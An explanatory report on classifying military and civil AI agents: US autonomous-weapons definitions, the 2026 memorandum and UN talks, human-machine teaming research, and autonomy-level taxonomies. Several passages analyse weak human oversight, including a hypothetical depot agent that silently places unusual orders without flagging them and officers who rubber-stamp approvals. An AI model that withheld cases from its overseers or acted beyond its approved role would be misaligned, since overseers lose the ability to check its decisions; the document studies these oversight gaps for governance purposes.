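It would help to ask whether the weapon is technically unable to strike without the operator's approval or whether only a procedure requires that approval, though outsiders can rarely tell. The Turkish firm STM says that a human operator fully carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strikes. STM disputes some analysts' conclusion that the drone was fully autonomous in Libya's civil war. Those analysts relied on reports that it attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator.

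Tan imagines a brigade launching a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a specific target group. Before the drones arrive, the tanks split up to find cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now search for them one by one.

If each drone can recognise the individual tanks that the operator chose, the original selection arguably still holds. If it can recognise only tanks in general, it is searching for a type of target, and no operator has selected the ones it finds. This problem grows with distance because the tanks have more time to move before the drones arrive. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the chosen tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres, possibly alongside tanks from other units or similar-looking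 vehicles.

The directive provides a partial answer that the essay doesn't discuss. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an engagement within limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or get more input from the operator. The swarm should therefore get operator input before it starts a new search, and if jamming has cut the link, it should stop the attack. But the rule would still allow the new search if the commander had intended all along to destroy the tanks wherever they went.

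The swarm also has to be classified years before it encounters a tank formation that scatters, because the first review comes before formal development. The classification at that point depends on the design. If the sponsor wants the swarm to continue with a general search after losing the formation, the sponsor is proposing an autonomous mode, and the proposal should go to the senior officials.

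Suppose an agent reads sensor feeds, picks targets and sends each one to a missile battery, which launches without anyone's approval. The agent has no warhead, so a literal reader might not classify it as a weapon. The missiles can't choose targets, so they don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon either. A reviewer who examined the two separately could miss that together they select and engage targets without an operator.

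The missiles are no longer semi-autonomous in this arrangement, because software supplies their targets and an operator must be a person. If they were exempt as semi-autonomous weapons, the rule on commanders should send them back for approval. The simplest reading is that the agent and the missiles make up one autonomous weapon system. But the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary and doesn't explain where one system ends and another begins.

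If an officer approves each pairing of missile and target, the arrangement becomes semi-autonomous. The decision tree includes no test of how carefully the officer approves them. Two hundred targets approved with one click would formally count as selected by the operator, just like the depot's two hundred orders.

### Whether the software is the weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want to settle cases like the target-assigning agent by rewriting the definition. Their version covers any agent that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by a human operator, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. Their argument runs as follows:

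1. The directive classifies a weapon by the human role in targeting, and its physical form doesn't matter.
2. Software that coordinates drones and missiles can select targets and decide when to strike, and it will soon do so without a human operator.
3. People still apply the definition to the drone or the munition.
4. So the definition should explicitly include the software.

The premise about the human role fits the phrase "select and engage", which doesn't refer to hardware. But function determines only whether a weapon is autonomous. The directive covers a system only if it is a weapon, and command software might not count as one.

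The claim about what software can do is partly a forecast. Bondar and Mande cite Ukraine's Delta, which helps units coordinate drones, tell friend from foe and analyse live video. Ukraine needs software like this because it has around 400 types of drone. But they also say that a typical strike with one small drone involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Their example is therefore evidence that software can help coordinate a force, but not that it decides whom to attack.

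Their account of autonomous drones is also inconsistent. They write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia's V2U drone coming closest, but later say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security reports that the V2U can apparently find, select and attack targets without an operator. If it can, it is still an autonomous munition, which the current definition easily covers.

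Still, the forecast is plausible. The Pentagon's Agent Network already searches for options before a commander sees them, and sending some of those options straight to a weapon would take little new technology. A rule that took effect only after this happened would be late.

The remaining premise, that people look only at the munition, has less support. Bondar and Mande give no case in which officials let command software avoid review because it wasn't a physical weapon. If Bondar and Mande are right that the definition is functional, it may already cover command software connected to weapons, and a sentence of clarification would then be enough.

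Their proposal is also much broader as they explain it than as they define it. They say it would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include the depot's agent when it orders fuel for an airbase. If every such agent needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, the officials would have little time to review the dangerous agents.

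A better boundary would treat everything between the last human decision and the strike as one weapon system. This would include the agent that sends targets to missiles, but not the fuel agent or a targeting tool whose recommendations a person actually judges before anything happens.

Bondar and Mande also want the US military to experiment with autonomy much sooner. Sending more software to review conflicts only partly with that goal, because exercises and experiments don't count as fielding. But a service would still need approval before formal development, and Bondar and Mande don't discuss how much delay that might cause.

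Tan's more modest proposals in Just Security would have the Pentagon keep its basic definitions, explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, and say where newer uses of AI belong. The example of the scattering tanks is a good reason to add that explanation. However, Tan also treats it as uncertain whether "any armored vehicle" is specific enough for a semi-autonomous weapon, although the directive already rules out general classes of target.

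The essay's quotation of the semi-autonomous definition also leaves out the words "intended to", so the definition seems to describe what a weapon can do. For the Altius, those two words could determine whether the senior officials review the drone. Bondar and Mande's version uses a test of capability, but unless the Pentagon also changed the exemption for weapons intended for semi-autonomous use, a sponsor could still avoid review by declaring that intention.

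Newer uses include what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which agents "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear where this falls under the directive. Proposing a course of action is decision support, but executing one could mean anything from booking a truck to launching a missile, so the Pentagon would have to classify each action separately. A list of worked examples would be easy to produce and update. Tan warns more broadly that loose terms can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. That may be true, but Tan doesn't identify an accident that a wrong label caused.

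Definitions also matter to the companies that supply the models. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. The directive doesn't define "fully autonomous," and a language model is more likely to be used in planning or command software than inside a munition. If a company and the Pentagon agreed to keep a model out of fully autonomous weapons, they would still have to decide whether an agent that assigns targets counts as one. It would count under Bondar and Mande's definition if no person approved the strikes. If the agreement covered only munitions, the model could choose every target without violating it.

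### The order to rewrite the directive

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, for updating the directive. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the annual reviews that follow are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. This concerns who may give orders to a weapon, which doesn't obviously require a new definition.

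NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported before the deadline that the order had put an obscure document at the centre of a debate in Washington about whether the government has adequate safeguards for military AI. By early December, three months after the deadline, there seemed to be no public sign of a new text or public explanation of a delay. The 2023 directive therefore appears to be the latest public version, though the department may have finished a revision without announcing it. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret.

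Small Wars Journal reports that the memorandum also directs officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, and that waivers can last no more than a year. A company that kept insisting on its own definition of an autonomous weapon might therefore risk losing its government contracts.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the Pentagon's 2023 review process into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress enacted that draft, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the senior review just by issuing a new directive.

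The draft also specifies what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records would be especially useful for the target-assigning agent, since investigators could see which component made the choice. The committee also wanted reports of failures and near misses to be collected centrally, which could eventually show whether they are more common in one class of weapons than another. However, the Arms Control Association says the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

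### The definition in the UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The draft text that experts negotiated in Geneva uses the same three verbs, and ThePrint reports that it calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over such systems.

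The Pentagon's definition has only two of the verbs, "select" and "engage". Read literally, the UN definition is narrower because it also requires the weapon to "identify" targets. Suppose a person marks ten vehicles as possible enemy tanks, and a weapon decides which of them to attack. The weapon selects and engages the targets, but a person arguably identified them. The difference may be slight in practice, because the Pentagon's directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement.

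The two texts differ more in the human role they require. The directive requires human judgement, while the Geneva draft requires both judgement and control. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the time, place and type of weapon, but have no way to affect the attack afterwards. A requirement for control would make that harder to justify, depending on what "context appropriate" allows.

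The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The treaty's review conference followed in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. But the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology.

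On 21 November the conference settled for giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. JURIST reports that states will draft the instrument before deciding whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In the meantime, each state can keep using its own definition to decide which weapons need special approval.

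## Human-machine teams

Many agentic systems advise on some decisions and act alone on others within a single job. Armed forces and aviation regulators often call the people and software involved a human-machine team.

The members of a human-machine team share a goal, rely on each other's work, and pass tasks between them as they work. Someone using a spreadsheet relies on it, but the two are not a team because the spreadsheet never takes over a task or hands one back. A factory robot and the supervisor watching it are not a team either, because the robot would finish its run even if the supervisor did nothing.

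The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has one of the more detailed official definitions of human-AI teaming. Its March 2024 guidance on machine learning divides teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps users achieve their own goals, and the designers decide in advance who does which tasks. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks in real time. For example, they might manage a flight's profile together, with the system controlling speed, including the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim. Tasks can pass between them, but only one of them handles a given task at a time.

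Only collaboration has all the features of a team, so EASA's term "teaming" also covers some systems that are closer to a tool with a user.

### Whether software can be a teammate

The word "teammate" suggests a colleague who understands the goal, notices when something is wrong and can take the blame. That may be too much to expect of software. EASA partly agrees. It uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" in its guidance for ease of reading, but notes that AI systems have only "situation representation". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that AI in warfare must always remain a tool and "must not become the carpenter".

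According to Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, US and British military documents refer to human-machine teaming but still treat AI as something people use for their own ends. A British concept note divides work according to what people and machines each do best. Bode objects that this assumes those strengths are fixed. Giving part of a job to a machine also changes the part that is left, and people are bad at staying alert when all they do is monitor.

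*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People who were better at inferring what the model knew did better with it, though no better alone. After accounting for each person's general skill at working with AI, the analysis found no sign that particular people did unexpectedly well on particular questions. This may mean that people adapted to the model but the model didn't adapt to them, though the evidence is indirect. The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, also date from 2024, and an agent that keeps notes on its user might adapt better.

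The depot's officer and purchasing agent still rely on each other. The word "teammate" is harmful because of the expectations it creates. If the officer assumes a teammate would mention an odd delivery address, but nobody has told the agent to check addresses, no one checks them.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", which here means one cycle of a decision rather than the tool-calling loop inside an agent. In Bode's account of targeting, a person in the loop must authorise the use of force. A person on the loop supervises a system that can find and fire on targets, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. When people are off the loop, or out of it, nobody takes part in the attack or oversees it.

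At the depot, the officer is in the loop if the officer approves each order, on the loop if orders go out after ten minutes unless the officer cancels them, and out of the loop if the agent places orders without giving the officer a chance to approve or cancel them.

DiNapoli finds this vocabulary in a 1965 review of AI for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The distinction worked well enough for simple machines, but with more complicated ones, whether a human is in the loop depends on which process is being considered. For example, adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, but on the loop for managing its speed.

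The US Air Force has the same problem with the uncrewed jets it is developing to fly beside crewed fighters. In 2022 its secretary described the pilot as "calling plays" for them. Suppose one of these jets abandons its play to deal with a sudden threat to the pilot. Whether the pilot is still on the loop depends on whether "the loop" means the whole mission or only the response to the threat.

Phrases such as "in the loop" also don't specify how much the person must contribute. The US Army's C-RAM system automatically detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and its operator has only a moment to authorise the shot. The operator is formally in the loop, but DiNapoli notes that some critics would count such a person as out of it.

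A team makes many decisions, so a single label such as "human in the loop" can't describe its whole workflow. The depot's agent might forecast demand, drop suppliers that look unsuitable, propose orders and chase late deliveries. The officer might approve every order, glance at the forecasts once a week and never see the dropped suppliers. The label would then describe the approvals but not most of the work that determined which orders the officer was asked to approve.

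The phrase "human in the loop" is more useful when a rule specifies the decision it applies to. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. This specifies which decisions need a person, though not how much the person must do. But according to DiNapoli, the term appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. A contractor who calls a drone "human in the loop" therefore hasn't answered any of the questions in the flow chart for senior review.

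### Distributed agency

Another approach is to study people, software and procedures together. Bode uses "agency" for the capacity to decide and act, and argues that people and AI systems working together have distributed agency. On this account, people, software and procedures jointly produce a decision, and studying the people or the software separately won't explain it. The people include those who designed the system and labelled its data, as well as its operators.

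Bode places working arrangements on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. Time pressure, too much data and automation bias can push an arrangement towards the machine end. Bode recommends that armed forces map where their arrangements lie on the spectrum and watch how they move.

Looking only at the operators after an accident can miss causes in the system's design. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the ship's touch-screen bridge system was in a mode that let other stations take over the steering. Control shifted inadvertently from the helm to another station, and the crew became confused. The Navy's first report blamed the crew, and the captain later faced a homicide charge. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the bridge system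 had made the crew's errors more likely. Although the case involves ordinary automation, the failure came from a task passing between stations without the crew realising, which could happen in any team that reassigns tasks during the work.

The main objection to distributed agency is that it blurs who is responsible. If everyone and everything contributed to a decision, each person can blame the rest. Bode acknowledges this problem. International law needs to hold humans accountable, and legal scholars have long worried about "responsibility gaps", where nobody seems accountable. Sometimes the person nearest to the accident instead takes the blame for a process they barely controlled, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

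The objection is strongest against Bode's claim, borrowed from social theory, that agency lies in the relations between people and machines rather than in either of them. A court cannot try a relation between a person and a program. The objection is weaker against the more modest claim that a decision results from many contributions. If the depot buys the wrong fuel, the causes might include a contractor's faulty supplier data, a manager's generous spending limit and the officer's hurried approval. Listing all three gives an investigator more people to question, provided someone had assigned those duties beforehand.

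Under EASA's simpler rule, the end user in a human-AI team always remains accountable for the operation. This avoids a gap in accountability, but in collaboration the system makes some of the decisions and the user has only partial authority. A pilot could be held accountable for a decision the software made, so the rule might create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

### Measuring whether the team helps

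Researchers have a fairly strict measure of whether teaming is worthwhile. Let *T* be the team's performance, *H* the human's alone and *A* the AI's alone. The team benefit is then

*T* − max(*H*, *A*).

A positive result means that the team did better than either the human or the AI alone, which researchers call synergy or complementarity. Doing better than the human alone is only "augmentation". If the AI alone did better than the team, the organisation could have achieved more by leaving the job to the AI.

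Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Gain over human | Team benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

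The hotel-review team looks like the bigger success when compared only with unaided people, but people were poor at the task and probably also at judging when to trust the AI.

Both teams could have done better. If people and AI made their mistakes independently, the person and the AI would both be wrong on about 5% of the birds (19% of 27%) and 12% of the reviews (45% of 27%). A team that always picked the right member's answer would then score about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The highest possible scores from picking are probably lower, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. But a team that talks its answers through doesn't have to pick one of them. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a January 2026 paper, points out that a team may settle on an answer that neither member proposed at first.

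In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

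The average team benefit was −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks was not, because there were only 34 results for them. The benefit depended even more on which member performed better alone. Teams gained when it was the human (+0.46) and lost when it was the AI (−0.54).

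These results are less informative about teams than the title might suggest, because in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is decision support. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance.

The same researchers now run an updated version that covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and analyse the studies. Its October 2026 results include 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Teams did better when people and AI handled different sub-tasks, though this could reflect other features of those experiments. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work,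 which takes time to publish, so many of the models studied are probably well behind today's.

Some recent experiments did find a positive team benefit. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three arrangements in a situation close to the depot's. In the first, people made stock decisions with advice from a conventional planning algorithm. In the second, a language model made the decisions with advice from the same algorithm. In the third, the team arrangement, people decided after the model had worked from the algorithm's output. Averaged over three inventory problems, the team scored 0.534 and the better of the other two arrangements scored 0.484, a benefit of 0.050, or about 10%.

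Riedl and Weidmann also found gains. People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o alone answered 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by about 24 percentage points, and the pairs also beat the model alone. Llama scored 39% alone, but working with it still raised people's performance by about 16 points. People even improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself.

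Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older data on 1,621 people, some of whom received an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two datasets involved different tasks and AI systems, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that being able to question the AI matters.

It is hard to know how far these gains will carry over to current models. As AI improves, it will more often be the stronger member of the team, and the 2024 analysis found losses in that case. Those losses alone wouldn't justify removing the person, because the law may require one and average accuracy gives harmless and disastrous mistakes the same weight. A team could score four points below the AI alone and still be the safer choice if the person reliably stopped the worst errors. But an organisation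 that makes this argument should have evidence about those errors, and not only evidence that its staff do better with the tool than without it.

### Whether being in a team triggers a review

Whether the main military and civil reviews apply depends on factors other than teamwork, such as who selects the targets or what purpose the provider declares. Reviewers may consider teamwork once a review is under way. For instance, senior officials check an autonomous weapon's interfaces, doctrine and training before it enters service. But an uncrewed jet would get this scrutiny because it might choose its own targets, whether or not it flew beside a pilot.

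EASA comes closest to a review that depends on teamwork. A system's level helps determine which safety objectives apply to it, along with how critical its function is. The depot is outside EASA's remit, but versions of its agent show how the levels differ:

| EASA level | User's authority | Equivalent at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1B: assistance | Full | The agent proposes orders, and the officer chooses and places them |
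| 2A: cooperation | Full | The agent places orders, and the officer can check and stop each one |
| 2B: collaboration | Partial | The agent and the officer share the work and reassign it during the day |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Limited, after an alert | The agent places orders alone, and the officer steps in when alerted |

Applicants must state whether each user will cooperate with the system, collaborate with it or do neither. They should also design against teamwork errors, such as a user losing track of who has which task. But a system moves from level 1 to level 2 because it can carry out decisions automatically, and only the step from 2A to 2B depends on how the team members work together.

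Much of this is still guidance or proposal. EASA (2026) lists detailed specifications that it proposed in November 2025 and a June 2026 draft that extends the guidance to level 3. The draft was open for comment until 12 August. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

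Others want to review the team itself. DiNapoli would have the Pentagon examine "hybrid" systems of people and machines as a whole. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) treats human-agent teams as a separate layer of governance with its own test. The range of situations people can handle, multiplied by whatever their tools add, must at least match the range of behaviour the agents can produce at their busiest. The idea is sensible, but counting the behaviours of a general-purpose agent would be difficult.

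For now, then, organisations mostly review the members of a team as tools or platforms.

### An agent that hands over the unusual cases

Suppose the depot's agent places routine orders itself and passes unusual ones to the officer. This kind of design has a large technical literature, which *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) mentions under the names "learning to defer" and "triage".

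The agent and the officer are still a team, though tasks pass between them in only one direction. Under EASA's scheme, this would be cooperation if the officer could check and stop any order. If the officer acted only on cases the agent flagged, it would be level 3A, advanced automation, which is beyond teaming. EASA classifies a system by the highest level it reaches and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. An agent that its users would call a teammate could therefore count as advanced automation.

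That seems right, because the biggest risk is in the cases the officer never sees. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 orders a month, of which 50 are unusual. It flags 40 of these for the officer, along with 60 routine orders flagged by mistake, and places the other 900 itself. Ten unusual orders then go out unreviewed, however well the officer judges the 100 flagged ones.

Since 60 of the 100 flagged orders turn out to be routine, the officer may get used to approving them without checking carefully. The officer may also fail to step in when the agent meets an unfamiliar case, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists among the mistakes people make in these partnerships.

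The officer's oversight depends heavily on how the agent decides what is unusual. If a fixed rule sends the officer every order above a certain price or from a new supplier, a reviewer can read the rule and work out which orders the officer won't see. If the model makes that judgement instead, it determines which decisions are left to a person. Researchers train models to defer, so Bode is too sweeping in listing the inability to say "I don't know" as typical of AI systems, but a model can still be confident about a case it has misunderstood.

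The depot should therefore review this agent as an autonomous platform, and the safety case should include an estimate of how many unusual orders the agent fails to hand over to the officer. If the depot reviewed the agent as a decision-support tool, on the grounds that the officer handles every difficult order, it would be relying on the agent to recognise which orders are difficult.

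## Proposed taxonomies of AI agents

The depot's agent can look like a tool, a platform or a teammate, depending on which part of its work one examines. Researchers have proposed finer classes, some based on a single scale and others on a profile of several scores.

If a depot's AI agent began to place orders, a classification scheme useful for governance would register the change and specify which review the depot now needed.

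### Single scales

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that ranks systems by how much they do without a person. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels for people controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. In the wording that engineers usually quote today, the computer:

1. offers no help
2. offers a complete set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one option
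5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting
7. acts, then always informs the person
8. acts, and informs the person only on request
9. acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it
10. decides everything and ignores the person

The line between a decision-support tool and an autonomous platform falls between levels 5 and 6. The depot's agent was at level 4 or 5 while the officer decided on each order. It would have been at level 6 with the ten-minute delay, and it reached at least level 7 once it placed orders itself. A rule about spending money without approval would apply equally to levels 6 to 10.

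A single level poorly describes a system that performs several functions. The filter that picks ten courses of action for a commander is only at level 3, although nobody sees the ones it discards. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by assigning separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The filter then has a high level for analysis and a low one for action, so a reviewer knows to examine the analysis.

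The best-known scale today is probably SAE International's scale for cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 a single system assists. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one. Unlike the ten-level scale, this one takes into account the setting as well as the machine.

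These scales don't specify which reviews each level requires. Lawmakers have to decide which duties apply at each level, and carmakers and regulators have disagreed about which level some cars belong to. *Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposes a similar scale for AI agents, using the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study. The scale is meant to help determine who is liable after an accident, not who must check the agent beforehand.

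### Levels set by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. The user is whoever makes the request, and may be another AI agent. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role. It illustrates them with an example in which the same agent is asked at every level to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

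| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and leads the research | Control everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | Edit the agent's work or take over a task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
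| 4 | Approver | Does the work and contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or a sign-off | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, finding its own way around obstacles | Read the logs or use an emergency off switch |

The model, tools and environment are the same in all five rows. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks.

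They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent's tools largely determine its agency. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that designers can't set the two independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so designers should limit what it can affect. They add five levels of agency:

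1. reasoning about text that someone supplies
2. safe local tools
3. read-only access to outside sources
4. changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts
5. changes that are costly to undo, such as payments

When the depot let the agent place orders instead of leaving them pending, it raised both the agent's autonomy and its agency, the combination Safin and Balta consider hardest to deploy. They sketch curves of equally workable designs but give no formula or data for them, so they have not measured how this combination affects difficulty. The effect would be weaker for a very reliable agent.

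The distinction between checkpoints and escalation is useful for reviewers. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step every time, while escalation relies on the agent to stop when it assesses that it needs help. A reviewer can confirm from the design that a checkpoint exists, but has to test whether an agent escalates the right cases.

The levels are hard to apply to an agent that proposes actions and waits for approval. Feng and colleagues include this behaviour at level 1, where the user does the planning, and at level 4, where the agent does. The depot's agent worked out what to buy, so it was arguably at level 4 even while the officer approved every order. The depot correctly called it a decision-support tool at that time. A rule requiring a safety case at level 4 and above would have applied six months earlier than the depot's own rule.

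At level 5 of the original scheme, the observer can stop the agent but can't redirect it, whereas in Safin and Balta's adaptation the human "monitors and can intervene". An agent that works alone under a supervisor who can redirect it is therefore at level 5 in the adaptation but has no clear place in the original.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is similar to a safety case but is meant to show that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the tools or the environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

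At the depot, adding the ordering tool would have triggered a check that nobody otherwise made. But a certificate wouldn't reveal that an officer had stopped reading the orders. Someone who approves two hundred orders with one click still has the role of approver in the system's design, and Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. A product that lets users turn on automatic approval, such as Claude Code, would presumably need a certificate for the highest level that setting allows.

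The proposal names one review, the autonomy case, and suggests that evaluators focus their testing on long-term planning at levels 4 and 5 and on how the agent asks for feedback at levels 2 and 3. It doesn't settle which levels need a safety case or senior approval. Feng and colleagues warn against treating the level as a measure of danger. If a level 4 agent can earn money after one easy approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that earns money on its own.

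Their method for measuring the level is less convincing. Testers would first run the agent without help and assign it level 5 if it reached a chosen success threshold. If it fell short, they would repeat the tasks with more and more help, and the amount it needed would determine its level. This makes the level depend on capability again. An agent that scores 90% alone would be at level 5 with a threshold of 85%, but at a lower level with a threshold of 95%, even though its design is the same.

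In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents and found that most operated across a range. ChatGPT Agent spanned levels 2 to 4. Its chat interface also handles ordinary questions at level 1, so users may not expect a request to trigger actions on websites. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses configure from templates, were at levels 1 to 3 during design and at level 5 once a database change could trigger them. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was at levels 4 to 5, the highest in the index, yet the researchers found no published safety evaluation specific to it.

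### Profiles with several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to generating new goals without limit, and generality is the range of tasks an agent can perform. Their autonomy scale runs from 0 to 5 and is adapted from the one used for self-driving cars. Staufer and colleagues treat level 3 on this scale as equivalent to level 2 on Feng's, so any rule that uses "level 3" has to specify the scale.

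Efficacy combines how much an agent can change with where it works:

| Impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. The depot was such an environment while the officer made the decisions. Once the officer no longer makes them, the agent doesn't fit any column well, because it places real orders without going through anyone at the depot but doesn't handle physical objects. One could still call the environment mediated because the supplier's staff deliver the fuel, but then the agent's score might not change when it gains the power to spend money. Much of what software agents do, such as making bank transfers and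 deleting files, is hard to classify for the same reason.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics that need refinement. They also stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, so a profile describes a particular deployment of a model. They recommend more rigorous oversight for higher scores but don't specify a review.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use eight dimensions, each with a score from 0 (non-agentic) to 3 (a speculative human-like level). Four of them make up "cognitive agency": knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and alignment with norms. The other four make up "environmental agency": perception, interactivity, mode of operation and use of context. A total of at least 6 out of 12 counts as high, which gives four types:

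| Type | Cognitive agency | Environmental agency | Example, as of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | Low | Low | Microsoft's Copilot Chat (4 and 2) |
| Research agent | High | Low | OpenAI's Deep Research (7 and 3) |
| Task agent | Low | High | Microsoft's Copilot agents (5 and 6) |
| Complex agent | High | High | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser (8 and 6) |

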